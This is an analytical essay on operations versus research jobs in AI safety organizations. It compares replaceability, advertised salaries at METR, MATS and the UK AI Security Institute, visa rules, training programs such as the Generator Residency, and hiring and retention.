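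At both levels, employers lose about a third as much value by hiring their second choice as by hiring nobody. The typical hire is therefore replaceable to a considerable extent, but far from completely. Rethink Priorities added that a typical second choice for a junior job, with a median value of $95,000, might barely be worth the cost of hiring. If so, some employers would leave the post empty, and their first choice would be worth much more than a comparison with the second choice suggests.

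These answers also don't distinguish operations from other work, and few of the respondents' organizations may have worked on AI safety. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and their valuations of the same kind of hire typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The ratio between the two columns may be more trustworthy than the amounts, because anyone who overestimated one loss probably overestimated the other.

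### The same test for researchers

If replaceability is a reason to reward operations staff less, it should count against replaceable researchers too. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and all the fellowships together will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with later performance. Some rejected applicants must therefore be about as good as the people who got in, and many of those fellows probably have a replacement who would have done nearly as well.

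The same source reports that many fellowships nevertheless admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that the programs see a sharp drop in quality below the people they accept. If the programs are right, another strong applicant would not take anyone's place, so all of that person's contribution would be a gain. Operations employers are in much the same position, since they also receive many applications and still can't find enough people they want to hire.

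Experience matters in research as well. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, though it describes the results as impressions and not a quantitative study. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that John Teichman of MATS concluded from interviews with hiring managers that organizations look for juniors who can already work independently, because there are too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. This makes senior researchers who can mentor others hard to replace, unlike beginners who need mentoring.

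Leaders surveyed in 2017 did not consistently rate research as scarcer than operations. When they named the skills needed at their own organizations and across effective altruism, operations and technical AI expertise each received a combined score of 23. Generalist research and management each scored 33, and administrators and office managers scored 16. The scores are old and cover a mixture of cause areas, but they fit the idea that scarcity varies within each kind of work.

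Researchers also compete with other groups to find the same results. Suppose a result would be worth 100 units a year to the field, and a rival group would have published it six months later. The researcher who finds it first adds 50 units, however weak the other applicants for that researcher's job were. Operations staff mostly don't face this competition, because other organizations won't close a nonprofit's accounts in the course of their own work.

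The best researchers, however, may be exceptionally hard to replace. If one is worth 10 or 20 times the average, as Rowe believes of that one hire, an ordinary runner-up would contribute far less. This is a good argument for rewarding exceptional research, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who is about as good as the next 50 applicants, and few people can know early in their careers which kind they will be. Dylan Richardson, another commenter on Wildeford's post, suspected that people can agree the field has enough researchers and still think it needs one more with their own unusual ideas.

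Operations work looks easier to replace than research when an office assistant is compared with an outstanding researcher, but the reverse is true when a chief of staff is compared with a new research fellow. An organization that ranks its junior researchers above its junior operations staff because they are harder to replace would have to show that the gap between the person hired and the next-best candidate was larger for the research jobs.

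### When the replacement is an AI agent

Some people in the field expect AI to automate safety research before it automates managing people and coordinating organizations. If so, operations staff could become harder to replace than researchers. Researchers do most of their work on computers, and a program can rerun an experiment to check the result. A chief of staff has to know whom the director trusts, persuade two teams to share an office, and notice that a valued colleague is about to resign.

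There is some evidence of this shift in research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says recent developments in AI have moved demand toward senior researchers and will likely reduce the need for junior ones. 80,000 Hours describes current AI models as agents capable of expert-level software engineering, and software engineering is a large part of the work of a junior researcher or research engineer.

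But agents with that ability could take over routine administration too. The coding that Palisade Research wanted for its office systems and the bookkeeping tasks at LawAI are digital and repetitive, and mistakes in most of them are easy to find and correct. An agent that can build software should be able to do much of this work. It is unclear how much AI safety organizations have already handed to agents, since they seem to have published little about it.

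*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that staff who run fellowships are usually very skeptical of letting AI review applications, except perhaps to reject the most obvious mismatches. This evidence is anecdotal, and it dates from spring 2026, so it may not hold for long. Reviewing applications also poses a particular difficulty, because applicants can use the same AI models to write what the reviewer wants to read.

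In the formula, an AI agent takes the place of the next-best candidate. If it can produce, at very little cost, 80 of the 100 units an operations manager would produce in a year, the manager adds at most 20, even when no other human applies. A shortage of human candidates would no longer make the job hard to fill. The same is true of a junior researcher whose experiments an agent could run. Automation therefore seems likely to widen the gap between routine and senior jobs in both fields more than the gap between operations and research.

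Replacing most researchers with agents would also change what operations staff do, because they would have fewer people to support. A nonprofit with five researchers and several hundred research agents would have hardly any visas to arrange, but it would need someone to control a very large computing bill, decide which files and accounts the agents may use, and deal with mistakes such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

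## Pay for operations and research compared

Pay is easier to compare than status, credit or influence, because several AI safety employers publish salary ranges for both operations and research jobs. METR, MATS and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each advertised enough jobs since 2025 to allow comparisons within one organization, where the city, the funders and most of the benefits are the same. The ranges show what an employer would offer a new hire, not what existing staff earn.

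### METR and MATS

METR advertised two senior operations jobs in 2025. The operations lead would set up its month-end close, and the *Director of Operations* would manage about five operations staff and advise the chief executive. Researchers apply through a single posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, which covers scientists, engineers and leaders of research teams. A copy from June 2026, titled *Member of Technical Staff*, lists a higher pay range.

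MATS trains researchers, and its research managers are the closest thing it has to research staff. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) describes a soft ops job in which the program manager finds senior researchers to act as mentors and proposes how many fellows each should get.

| Employer | Job | Advertised | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Operations lead | 2025 | $181,000–240,000 |
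| METR | Director of operations | 2025 | $257,000–296,464 |
| METR | Research staff | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR | Research staff | June 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| MATS | Operations generalist | September 2026 | $45–65 an hour, or about $94,000–135,000 |
| MATS | Program manager | September 2026 | About $150,000–180,000 |
| MATS | Research manager (Berkeley) | October 2026 | $130,000–180,000 |

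The annual figure for the MATS generalist assumes 40 paid hours a week all year.

METR's pay range for an operations lead ends $10,000 below the bottom of its March 2026 range for researchers. The operations director would earn about as much as a lower-paid researcher, because the director's range falls entirely within the bottom quarter of the research range. METR also said it might pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated maximum.

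At MATS, an operations generalist earns much less than a research manager, but the program manager's range starts $20,000 above the research manager's. Seniority probably explains part of the generalist's lower pay, since MATS counts internships as experience for that job but wants two to five years from research managers. The rest seems to depend on knowledge of AI safety. A program manager has to judge which research deserves support, while a generalist only needs a general understanding of what MATS does and why it matters.

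METR's older advertisements suggest that the gap between the groups was once smaller. In 2024, its *Head of Operations* advertisement offered $209,000–276,000, and its *Head of People* advertisement offered $275,000–315,000 to someone who would lead hiring and staff development. At about the same time, METR offered research scientists $158,000–365,000 and research engineers $180,000–420,000. The head of people would have started above the middle of the scientists' range. Two years later, METR's lowest advertised research salary was $286,000, more than the most it had offered a head of operations in 2024. But the jobs have also changed, so only part of the difference is a change in what METR pays for the same work.

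Referral bonuses also hint at what employers will pay to find someone. In December 2025, METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* position. The bonus for its director of operations was $10,000. The researcher's bonus was also larger as a share of the midpoint of each role's salary range, at 6% against less than 4%. LawAI, by contrast, offers $5,000 for a referral to any of its open positions.

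### Technical jobs that are not research

Some of METR's support jobs pay about as much as its research jobs. In August 2026, METR offered $260,937–471,969 for a *System Administrator*, an operations role that involves managing user accounts, tracking laptops, setting up new hires and answering technical support requests. In the same month, it offered $286,000–503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a role running its tests on AI models. In September, it offered $402,048–578,583 for a *Chief Information Security Officer*, with a maximum well above the one for researchers.

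If these ranges are right, METR pays for technical skill more than for closeness to research. But by November, METR's profile on the job site 4 Day Week listed an IT systems engineer at $153,000–215,000. That may be a more junior job, or the system administrator's job with a new title and a corrected range. The security officer's pay is therefore stronger evidence that METR pays for technical skill, because it was still high in November, at $492,000–578,000.

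### The technical talent allowance

AISI studies the risks of advanced AI and tests new models for the UK government. Its staff are civil servants, and civil service pay bands are far below what AI companies offer, so AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salaries of its technical staff. AISI's *Careers* describes the allowance as part of the salary.

A research engineer at Level 4, the lowest level AISI advertised in April 2026, has a base salary of £42,495. The allowance adds £42,505 to £52,505, which at least doubles the salary. At Level 6, the allowance adds 82% to 96% to base salary.

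Operations staff get no such allowance. AISI's *Operations Associate* is a junior employee who processes grant claims and improves systems. Its *Strategy & Operations Manager* works on the alignment research team. In August 2026 AISI also advertised for a head of business operations, who would lead a team of generalists and engineers and redesign how the institute runs.

| Employer | Job | Advertised | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
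|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Operations associate | May 2026 | £36,735–43,020 | None | £36,735–43,020 |
| AISI | Research engineer, Level 4 | April 2026 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 | £85,000–95,000 |
| AISI | Strategy and operations manager | January 2026 | £54,415–64,995 | None | £54,415–64,995 |
| AISI | Research engineer, Level 5 | April 2026 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 | £105,000–115,000 |
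| AISI | Head of business operations | August 2026 | £69,675–82,860 | None | £69,675–82,860 |
| AISI | Research engineer, Level 6 | April 2026 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £125,000–135,000 |

The head of business operations would earn slightly more than a Level 6 engineer if the engineer received no allowance, but the allowance raises the engineer's pay to at least £55,000 above the head's starting salary. New civil servants normally join at the bottom of their pay band, so an outsider hired as head of business operations should expect £69,675 rather than £82,860. AISI's *Workstream Lead*, a Level 6 job advertised in the same month, offered £125,000–135,000.

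### Two equal leaders

In June 2026 AISI advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer, "equal co-leaders" who are jointly responsible for the strategy, delivery and reputation of an institute with about 200 staff. It offered the Director £100,000–162,500 and the Chief Research Officer £230,000–240,000, so the Chief Research Officer's minimum salary was £67,500 above the Director's maximum.

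The Director, who is responsible for operations, would earn much less than a colleague with equal authority over the same institute, which shows how much pay can differ between people with the same formal influence. The Director's job is not purely operations, however, because it also covers policy and national security.

AISI wants a Chief Research Officer with a significant body of original research on advanced AI. That person could probably earn far more than £240,000 at an AI company. The Director needs experience leading a complex organization and advising ministers or their equivalents, which many senior civil servants have. The difference in pay may therefore be due more to competition from other employers than to which role AISI considers more important.

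### Who can get a visa

Researchers also tend to get better terms on visas, which may matter more to a foreign candidate than an extra £10,000. AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Candidates for non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status in the UK.

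Under the same rule, AISI might sponsor a visa for its Chief Research Officer, but the Director has to meet the ordinary requirements. Technical roles are not guaranteed sponsorship, though, and AISI offered none in its April 2026 campaign for research engineers.

MATS offers no visa sponsorship to its operations generalist. Sponsorship may be possible for research managers, and MATS offers visa support to "excellent candidates" for program manager. METR warned in 2024 that sponsoring visas was especially difficult for operations roles. It told applicants for its *Technical Recruiter* role, which offered $150,000–200,000, to expect no visa. By 2025 METR thought it could probably sponsor its operations lead.

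Some of this is due to immigration law rather than the employer's preferences. The American H-1B visa is for specialized jobs that normally require a degree in a particular field. It is hard to show that a job combining payroll, contracts and office furniture meets that requirement, however good the candidate is.

Visa rules may raise operations pay by shrinking the pool of candidates. The effect is probably small for junior jobs, where local applicants are plentiful, and larger for senior jobs that need someone who already knows the field.

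### How far to trust a salary range

An advertised salary range doesn't show where in the range the employer expects to hire. METR's research range covers everyone from a new engineer to the leader of a research team, while its director of operations is one job at one level. Comparing the maximums therefore overstates the gap between people of similar seniority, and comparing the minimums, which are nearly equal, understates it.

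LawAI's salary range for a director of operations or chief operating officer is $150,000–280,000, with pay depending partly on whether the person works in Washington, in Cambridge or remotely. A salary at the bottom of the range could therefore reflect location rather than how much LawAI values the work.

Pension contributions also complicate the comparison. According to its careers page, AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to an employee's pension, which would be about £12,300 on a Level 4 engineer's base of £42,495. But the research engineer advertisement gives a contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000, including the allowance. The allowance doubles the engineer's pension contribution if the advertisement is right, and otherwise doesn't affect it.

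Many advertisements also survive only as copies on job boards, and the copies can differ. Vacancies are an unrepresentative sample of jobs, because an employer desperate for a security officer will advertise a high salary, while the salary of a finance manager who has been in the job for six years isn't advertised.

The gaps at METR and AISI are too large and too consistent across jobs for any of this to eliminate them. The pay ranges support the conclusion that these employers pay most researchers more than most operations staff, but they don't show precisely how much more researchers earn than operations staff with the same experience.

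### What people could earn elsewhere

A pay gap between two jobs does not prove that either is undervalued. Employers usually have to pay enough to stop people from leaving, and researchers could leave for jobs that pay extremely well. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in an attempt to match those outside offers. AI companies often give staff shares as well, so even a competitive base salary can mean a large pay cut.

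*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that whether pay is reasonable depends on what the person would earn elsewhere. It gives the example of a project that needs someone with the competence of a neurosurgeon and offers $200,000 a year, by far its highest salary. Colleagues may find that generous, but the neurosurgeon would probably be taking a large pay cut.

An example shows how this changes the comparison. The two nonprofit salaries are close to the midpoints of METR's ranges for its operations lead and its research staff, and the other numbers are invented.

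| | Researcher | Operations manager |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit salary | $350,000 | $210,000 |
| Best outside offer | $700,000 | $220,000 |
| Pay given up | $350,000 | $10,000 |
| Salary as a share of outside offer | 50% | 95% |

The researcher earns $140,000 more than the operations manager but gives up far more income by working at the nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore pays the operations manager better relative to outside offers.

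Whether the nonprofit undervalues operations also depends on the marginal value of each job. Suppose the researcher adds $1 million of value a year and the operations manager adds $600,000. Each then earns 35 cents per dollar of marginal value, so neither job is undervalued relative to the other. If the manager also adds $1 million, the manager earns only 21 cents per dollar, and the nonprofit undervalues operations in pay even though it pays nearly the full market rate. If the manager adds $300,000, the manager earns 70 cents per dollar, and research is the undervalued job.

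Outside offers can therefore explain a pay gap without justifying it, because what an employer has to pay can differ from the marginal value of the work to that employer. The difference can be large for people whose skills matter mainly in AI safety. For example, MATS badly needs people who know which young researchers will make good mentors, a skill that a bank doesn't need.

MATS nonetheless pays its program managers at least as well as its research managers. It may base pay on more than what candidates could earn elsewhere, or candidates for program manager may have well-paid alternatives. MATS invites researchers to apply for the program manager job, and they could presumably go back to research.

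Senior operations staff may have better outside offers than the example suggests. In 2024 METR wanted a head of operations with at least three years of management consulting or equivalent experience, such as a leadership role at a fast-growing start-up. Some of these people could earn more than $220,000 elsewhere. A fair comparison would use actual offers, which employers could collect by asking candidates what other jobs they were considering.

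Pay elsewhere in government is a rough benchmark for AISI's operations staff. In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice (2025) advertised for a head of operations in its AI directorate, at £61,201–69,338 in London. AISI's *Head of Business Operations* offered £67,250–79,440 in March 2026. The jobs may not be at the same grade, but AISI does not seem to pay less than the ministry. AISI's engineers have much better-paid alternatives, and the allowance makes up only part of the difference.

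### Extra pay for less recognition

In economics, a "compensating differential" is extra pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job, such as night shifts or danger. If the low recognition of operations work counts as such a feature, operations should pay more than an equally demanding job with more recognition.

The forum post *Operations is really demanding* builds on 80,000 Hours' point about low recognition, adding that operations staff are never quite off duty because an organization's systems run day and night and mistakes have serious consequences. Someone who has to answer the phone when a fellow's housing falls through at midnight has a claim to extra pay, even if colleagues admire the job.

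The theory predicts that operations work will pay more than the same work would if it came with more recognition, not that it will pay more than research. METR's researchers are paid more than its operations staff and probably get more recognition, but their skills are also scarcer among the people AI companies want to hire. The advertised pay ranges therefore can't show whether there is a premium for low recognition, because a larger premium for technical skill could outweigh it.

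The size of any premium depends on how much extra the last person an employer needs to hire would want, not on what the average person would want. Suppose ten people could do an operations job. Six don't mind the lack of recognition, and the other four would want an extra $30,000. If employers need only five people, they can fill every post without a premium. If they need eight, at least two will want the extra $30,000, and since employers can't easily tell who minds, they will probably have to offer it to all eight.

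This suggests the premium should be small or absent in junior jobs with many applicants, and larger in senior jobs that employers struggle to fill. It also means that a missing premium doesn't prove operations staff are accepting an unfair deal, since enough good people may like the work and not care whether anyone notices it.

Higher pay is also less likely to make up for low status when salaries are secret. Colleagues who know what everyone earns may take a high salary as a sign that the job is important, in which case a raise narrows the status gap too. If they don't know about the raise, they go on treating the job as before. For an operations manager whose complaint is about being left out of decisions, an extra $30,000 a year may not make up for that.

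### Why employers don't simply pay more

If employers value operations as highly as they often say, it seems odd that they don't raise the pay until they can hire the people they want. A small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a dollar spent on operations managers achieves several times as much as one spent on the average position. An employer who believed this would have good reason to spend more on them.

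METR raised the advertised pay for its director of operations after first posting the job in August 2025. By April 2026, one copy of the *Director of Operations* posting gave a range of $296,464–340,934, which is 15% above the original range and starts at the original maximum. Another copy from about the same time gives $285,000–335,000. METR was probably finding the job hard to fill, but it also raised its research range by 12% to 14% in roughly the same period, so this may have been a raise for everyone rather than a new view of operations.

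Offering higher pay to attract a new hire also costs more than it appears to, because existing staff will expect the same. Suppose a nonprofit has five operations managers on $210,000 and could attract a sixth for $250,000. If it raises the others to match, the sixth manager costs $450,000 a year (250,000 + 5 × 40,000). A director who believes a sixth manager would add $400,000 of value, nearly twice the current salary, could still be right not to hire one.

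The same problem applies to researchers, but their wide salary range makes it easier to manage. METR can offer a new researcher $450,000 without implying that everyone in the same role should get it. Its operations ranges are much narrower, so an unusually high offer to one person would stand out more.

Nonprofits may also base pay on what other nonprofits pay. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites an analysis of the financial records of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, which found that chief executives' pay depended strongly on what similar-sized organizations paid and only modestly on performance. The post suggests that many talented people might work for nonprofits if pay were higher and matched performance better. If employers set operations salaries in the same way, those salaries could stay low even if every director privately thought they should be higher.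 This is a guess, because the analysis covered only chief executives.

Directors may also doubt that a higher salary would get them better operations staff. It should attract more applicants, but an employer who can't tell excellent candidates from adequate ones would mostly pay more for the same quality of work. Donors limit pay too, since many of them dislike high salaries at charities.

Government employers have less freedom to set pay. AISI can't simply decide to pay its head of business operations £125,000, because the job belongs to a civil service pay band. It already has an exception for technical staff and could conceivably get one for hard-to-fill operations jobs, but someone would have to persuade the government that ordinary pay isn't attracting good enough people.

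### One scale for both groups

Some employers avoid separate pay decisions by putting different jobs on a common scale, as AISI does for its deputy directors. The *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* leads what the job advertisement describes as "effectively a COO function", which includes finance, hiring and human resources. The *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* co-leads about 120 researchers, engineers and program managers. Both jobs offered £81,000–117,800 in early 2026.

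The research deputy could therefore start on £4,000 less than the most junior research engineer in AISI's April advertisement. AISI doesn't require this deputy to be a hands-on technical specialist, and neither deputy's advertisement mentions the allowance. Pay at this level divides by technical expertise, which puts a manager of researchers in the same group as a manager of operations.

Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that assesses animal charities, has published the formula it uses to set wages, which lets employees see what determines their pay and argue about it. Publishing a formula doesn't guarantee that operations and research get equal treatment, because the formula can begin with a separate market rate for each job. To judge whether an employer values the two kinds of work equally, an operations manager can start with how the formula assigns jobs to levels.

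Paying researchers and operations staff on the same scale is expensive when their outside offers differ. For example, a nonprofit might pay 20 researchers $350,000 each and five operations staff $210,000 each. Raising the operations staff to $350,000 would cost $700,000 a year, enough to hire two more researchers. If the nonprofit instead kept total pay fixed and paid everyone the same, each person would get $322,000. Each researcher would lose $28,000, or 8%, and each operations employee would gain $112,000.

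Whether that is a good trade depends on who would leave and who would join. Researchers who have already turned down $700,000 may not quit over another $28,000, but new ones might be harder to recruit. The extra $112,000 could attract much better operations candidates, or it could go to people who would have taken the job anyway.

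## Who applies for operations jobs and who stays

Low pay may not be the main obstacle to hiring better operations staff. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a short article from early 2026, reports that people interested in the field generally want to do research rather than manage other people's. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers are much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates are interested.

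Low status could explain this, but so could personal preference. Someone who came to AI safety because the research fascinated them might prefer research work even if everyone admired operations just as much. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who ruled out operations about their reasons.

### Trying research first

If low status does put people off operations, it should affect the order in which they try careers. Wildeford described people who turn to operations only after clearly failing at research. This would give employers weaker operations candidates only if the same people tend to be good at both.

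Suppose 100 people enter the field and 20 of them would be excellent at operations. Ninety try research first, and 30 of those succeed and stay in it. If skill at research is unrelated to skill at operations, those 30 include six of the excellent operators. The other 14 are among the 70 remaining people, so the share is still 20%. If research employers instead look for general competence and take nine of the excellent operators, 11 remain among the 70, or about 16%.

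Either way, the average candidate is hardly any worse, but there are 30% to 45% fewer excellent ones. The drop is larger if some people leave the field after failing at research. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an employer should worry less about hiring failed researchers than about the people who never apply.

People might also take operations work as a way into research. There is little direct evidence of this, and student organizers are probably the closest case. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide from summer 2026, describes organizers of university AI safety groups who may do operations, strategy, events, recruiting and research in a single week. That looks like good preparation for soft ops, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most organizers still aim to become researchers, because they usually study computer science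 or something related and because technical jobs tend to pay better.

An employer who hires such a person may get a capable operations associate for a year or two and then have to fill the job again.

### Training places and qualified applicants

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation published a joint post, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, comparing the number of fellowships for research and for other careers. Kairos runs training programs for people entering AI safety, and Constellation hosts people working in the field at its Berkeley offices. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They found only about seven fellowships for other careers, with around 300 fellows, or roughly one place for every seven or eight in research.

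These estimates come from organizations that were launching a program for generalists in the same post, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap. The research figure combines public and private information with extrapolation from data that ended in late 2024.

The figure of 300 is too high for operations, because none of the seven programs trains people for that work. They cover journalism, entrepreneurship, American and European policy, communications, and organizing university groups.

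It's less clear that 300 training places are too few. Kairos and Constellation also say that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the training places are split in roughly the same proportion as the existing workforce. Evidence of a shortfall would have to show that employers want a different mix from the one they have.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) analyzes three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. The board tagged 43% as needing research skills and 19% as needing operations skills. Until mid-2024 the board counted strategy as operations, and a rough correction for this lowers the operations share to about 15%. There were therefore two or three research postings for every operations posting, a much smaller gap than the one between research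 and operations training places.

The gap reverses for leadership jobs. Of 349 postings with titles such as director, head or chief, 36% had the operations tag and only 9% had the research tag. The tags cover only the most important skills, so a director might still need to understand research. Many jobs never appear on the board, and Zurek expects senior ones to be especially underrepresented.

The lack of training programs matters more for soft ops than for specialist roles such as accounting, where applicants are already trained. A newcomer to soft ops has few ways to show judgment about the field. Aspiring researchers can follow a familiar series of courses and fellowships, so they know the next step even when it is hard to reach. According to Kairos and Constellation, the usual route for a generalist is to run a strong university group and then hope that someone offers a job. A cautious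 person might choose research for its clearer path alone, without thinking any less of operations.

According to the post, research postings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research postings often attract between zero and five, despite receiving hundreds of applications. To count as qualified for a non-research job, an applicant needed strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

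This comparison is based on Kairos and Constellation's own hiring and on anecdotes from organizations they don't name. The non-research examples are mainly jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory BlueDot course provides, so the comparison leaves out the jobs that are probably easiest to fill. The figures are therefore not evidence that an organization hiring a payroll officer would get only zero to five qualified applicants.

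Some employers report less trouble finding candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews in 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

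Both accounts could be accurate, because twenty people may look good on paper but only a few do well when tested. One organization in the interviews found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

The number of applications also means less than it once did. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research training program, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It says the number of strong applications also rose, but more slowly. One recruiter in the interviews described applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés when they got on a call.

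### What employers told MATS and 80,000 Hours

MATS's 23 interviews in late 2025 pointed mainly to a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Among researchers, technical organizations most wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Demand was also growing for "Amplifiers", who support research, manage projects across organizations and turn technical work into action.

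This is hard to reconcile with what Kairos and Constellation reported after talking to about 30 senior leaders over six months. They claim that the hardest roles to fill are those for generalists, founders, communications professionals, chiefs of staff and senior operational staff with special expertise, not research roles.

The groups probably disagree partly because they asked different people about different kinds of work. MATS trains researchers, and most of its interviews were about technical work. Kairos and Constellation had been running programs to bring people into the field and had struggled to hire for their own non-research jobs.

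The two surveys that put senior management and operations at the top of the list support Kairos and Constellation. 80,000 Hours ran one of them and doesn't name the grantmaker behind the other. It gives no percentages for either, so readers can't tell whether these jobs came first by a wide or narrow margin. The survey it ran may be the 2025 survey of 38 leaders, whose published results include chiefs of staff among four hard-to-find profiles but don't rank the four.

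All of these sources describe experienced people who can manage others as scarce, but none reports a shortage of junior operations staff. The evidence for a shortage is therefore much stronger for directors of operations and chiefs of staff than for operations staff in general.

A shortage of supervisors also affects how organizations choose among candidates. According to MATS, it leaves them little room for hiring mistakes, so they rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. MATS was describing research, but a nonprofit without a head of operations faces the same problem when considering a promising operations associate. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, similarly argued in a comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that a field can need more people while its organizations lack the managers to take them on.

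Some employers get around this by watching people work before hiring them. A commenter on the April post said their organization had found many of its best staff by noticing which volunteers got things done. It now runs volunteer days on projects outside its core work, such as solstice celebrations, partly to find such people. This approach should work well for people who live nearby and can afford to volunteer.

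### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation's own remedy was the Generator Residency, a program in Berkeley that gave generalists mentors, office space and money for projects. It ran from June 15 to August 28, 2026, and the organizers planned to take 15 to 30 people. They hoped that most residents who wanted a job would find a full-time one at an effective organization within 12 months of the program's end.

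The deadline for that goal is therefore August 2027, and neither organization seems to have published placement figures yet. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first residents and their projects, which shows what kind of generalist the program attracts.

Two residents worked as chiefs of staff, one for the founder of a new organization and one for a team leader at Constellation. Another worked on recruiting and strategy at METR. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field, most of whom had presumably learned on the job, and used their answers to design a course in managing people. Bryan Sukidi was building a shared directory that would let organizations find strong candidates from one another's programs and hiring rounds.

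At least a dozen of the 27 were working on ways to recruit, train or place other people. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, for example, planned a three-day workshop for mid-career professionals, including people from finance and operations. Almost nobody described work on accounts, contracts or office systems as a main project. The residency may well produce good program managers and founders, but it seems unlikely to produce finance managers.

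Even if most residents find jobs, it will be hard to know whether they would have found them without the residency, because people who win a place in a selective program might have been hired anyway. The organizers could learn more by also tracking the applicants they nearly accepted and comparing how many in each group have jobs a year later.

Since April, SPAR has also added a category for generalist projects, MATS has started a track for founders and field-builders, and Gen Stream has begun offering a short program in London for people early in their careers. Gen Stream's organizers say they ran into this gap themselves, and they warn that a cohort may not go ahead without enough interest or suitable applicants. Kairos reports, without giving a number, that many more people have begun moving from research to generalist work. If that's right, publicity and a few new programs took only months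 to change what people apply for, which would be surprising if people had been choosing research purely because they loved it.

### Shortages that employers cause themselves

Many rejected applicants have a different explanation, which is that good candidates exist and employers put them off or fail to recognize them.

Five people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained about job advertisements that seemed to combine an organization's unmet needs into one role. Four had seen job titles and terms that don't match those used elsewhere, so a specialist searching for the usual title might never find the vacancy.

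An experienced manager made a sharper version of this complaint in an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Organizations had approached the manager about many senior operations jobs, but few seemed worth applying for. Some consisted mostly of setting up processes, and others sounded like a list of tasks the existing leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less said that the new hire, not being technical, would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions. The writer admitted that every job involves some grunt work and didn't claim to know how common such advertisements were.

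In a small nonprofit, the advertisement may be accurate. If there is only one operations employee, that person will deal with the payroll provider, the retreat and the broken laptop. Clearer wording would help applicants decide, but it wouldn't make the job strategic. A larger organization can split the work between a director and an associate instead of asking a director to do all of it.

Hiring processes also drive people away. One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours. Eight interviewees had met job interviewers who were still learning to assess experience like theirs. Seven of the professionals eventually felt that continuing was unsustainable. A public health specialist commenting on the article had heard from several people that former government employees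 are too rigid for AI safety.

Employers also ask for prior knowledge of AI safety, which some jobs need more than others. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, describes the effort to gain it in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. In six months Marais rebuilt one organization's website, led a redesign of another's events page, took a course and went to a conference, while treating paid work "like a side project". By June Marais had promising leads but no contract. Marais is not an operations specialist, but people with backgrounds in communications and management responded to the article with similar accounts.

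One reader objected that if demand for generalists were huge, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. The reader compared the field to publishing, which is famously competitive, and suggested that people should at least say it lacks *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire highly skilled generalists, asked how an advertisement could convey that. Calling a job "senior" puts off talented young people, while "if you can do this, apply" mostly tests the applicant's confidence. Asking trusted friends for names works better, but West pointed out that it means never hiring outside one's own circle.

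The complaints show that employers lose some good candidates, but not that hiring those candidates would solve the shortage. Most of the complaints come from people who haven't been hired, and an applicant usually can't tell whether the employer misjudged them or found someone better. Employers also rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

An employer could test this by waiving the requirement for AI safety knowledge in half of its hiring rounds for similar jobs and comparing the new employees' performance after a year. In an earlier set of interviews, a leader described a senior professional with no AI safety experience, hired to work with outside institutions, who learned enough in weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency. That case is encouraging, but one success is weak evidence about the average hire, particularly when leaders are more likely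 to mention the hires that worked out.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. If excellent operators go into research, employers see weak applicants and add more screening. This makes operations harder to get into, which gives other excellent operators another reason to choose research.

### Who leaves

Much less is known about who stays in operations jobs. No AI safety organization seems to publish how many of its operations staff leave each year, or how their turnover compares with that of its researchers.

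In reply to a forum post about how demanding operations is, a Rethink Priorities employee wrote that the organization had taken steps to make the work easier, that nobody had left its operations team, and that the team consistently reported being happy. The employee called the comment a slightly shameless plug, and the organization was advertising several operations jobs at the time. No comparable newer figure seems to exist.

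Even an accurate report of no departures is weak evidence of good retention when the team is small. If each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, about half of four-person teams would lose nobody that year without doing anything special (0.85⁴ ≈ 52%). Twenty organizations could learn far more by pooling their figures than any of them could alone.

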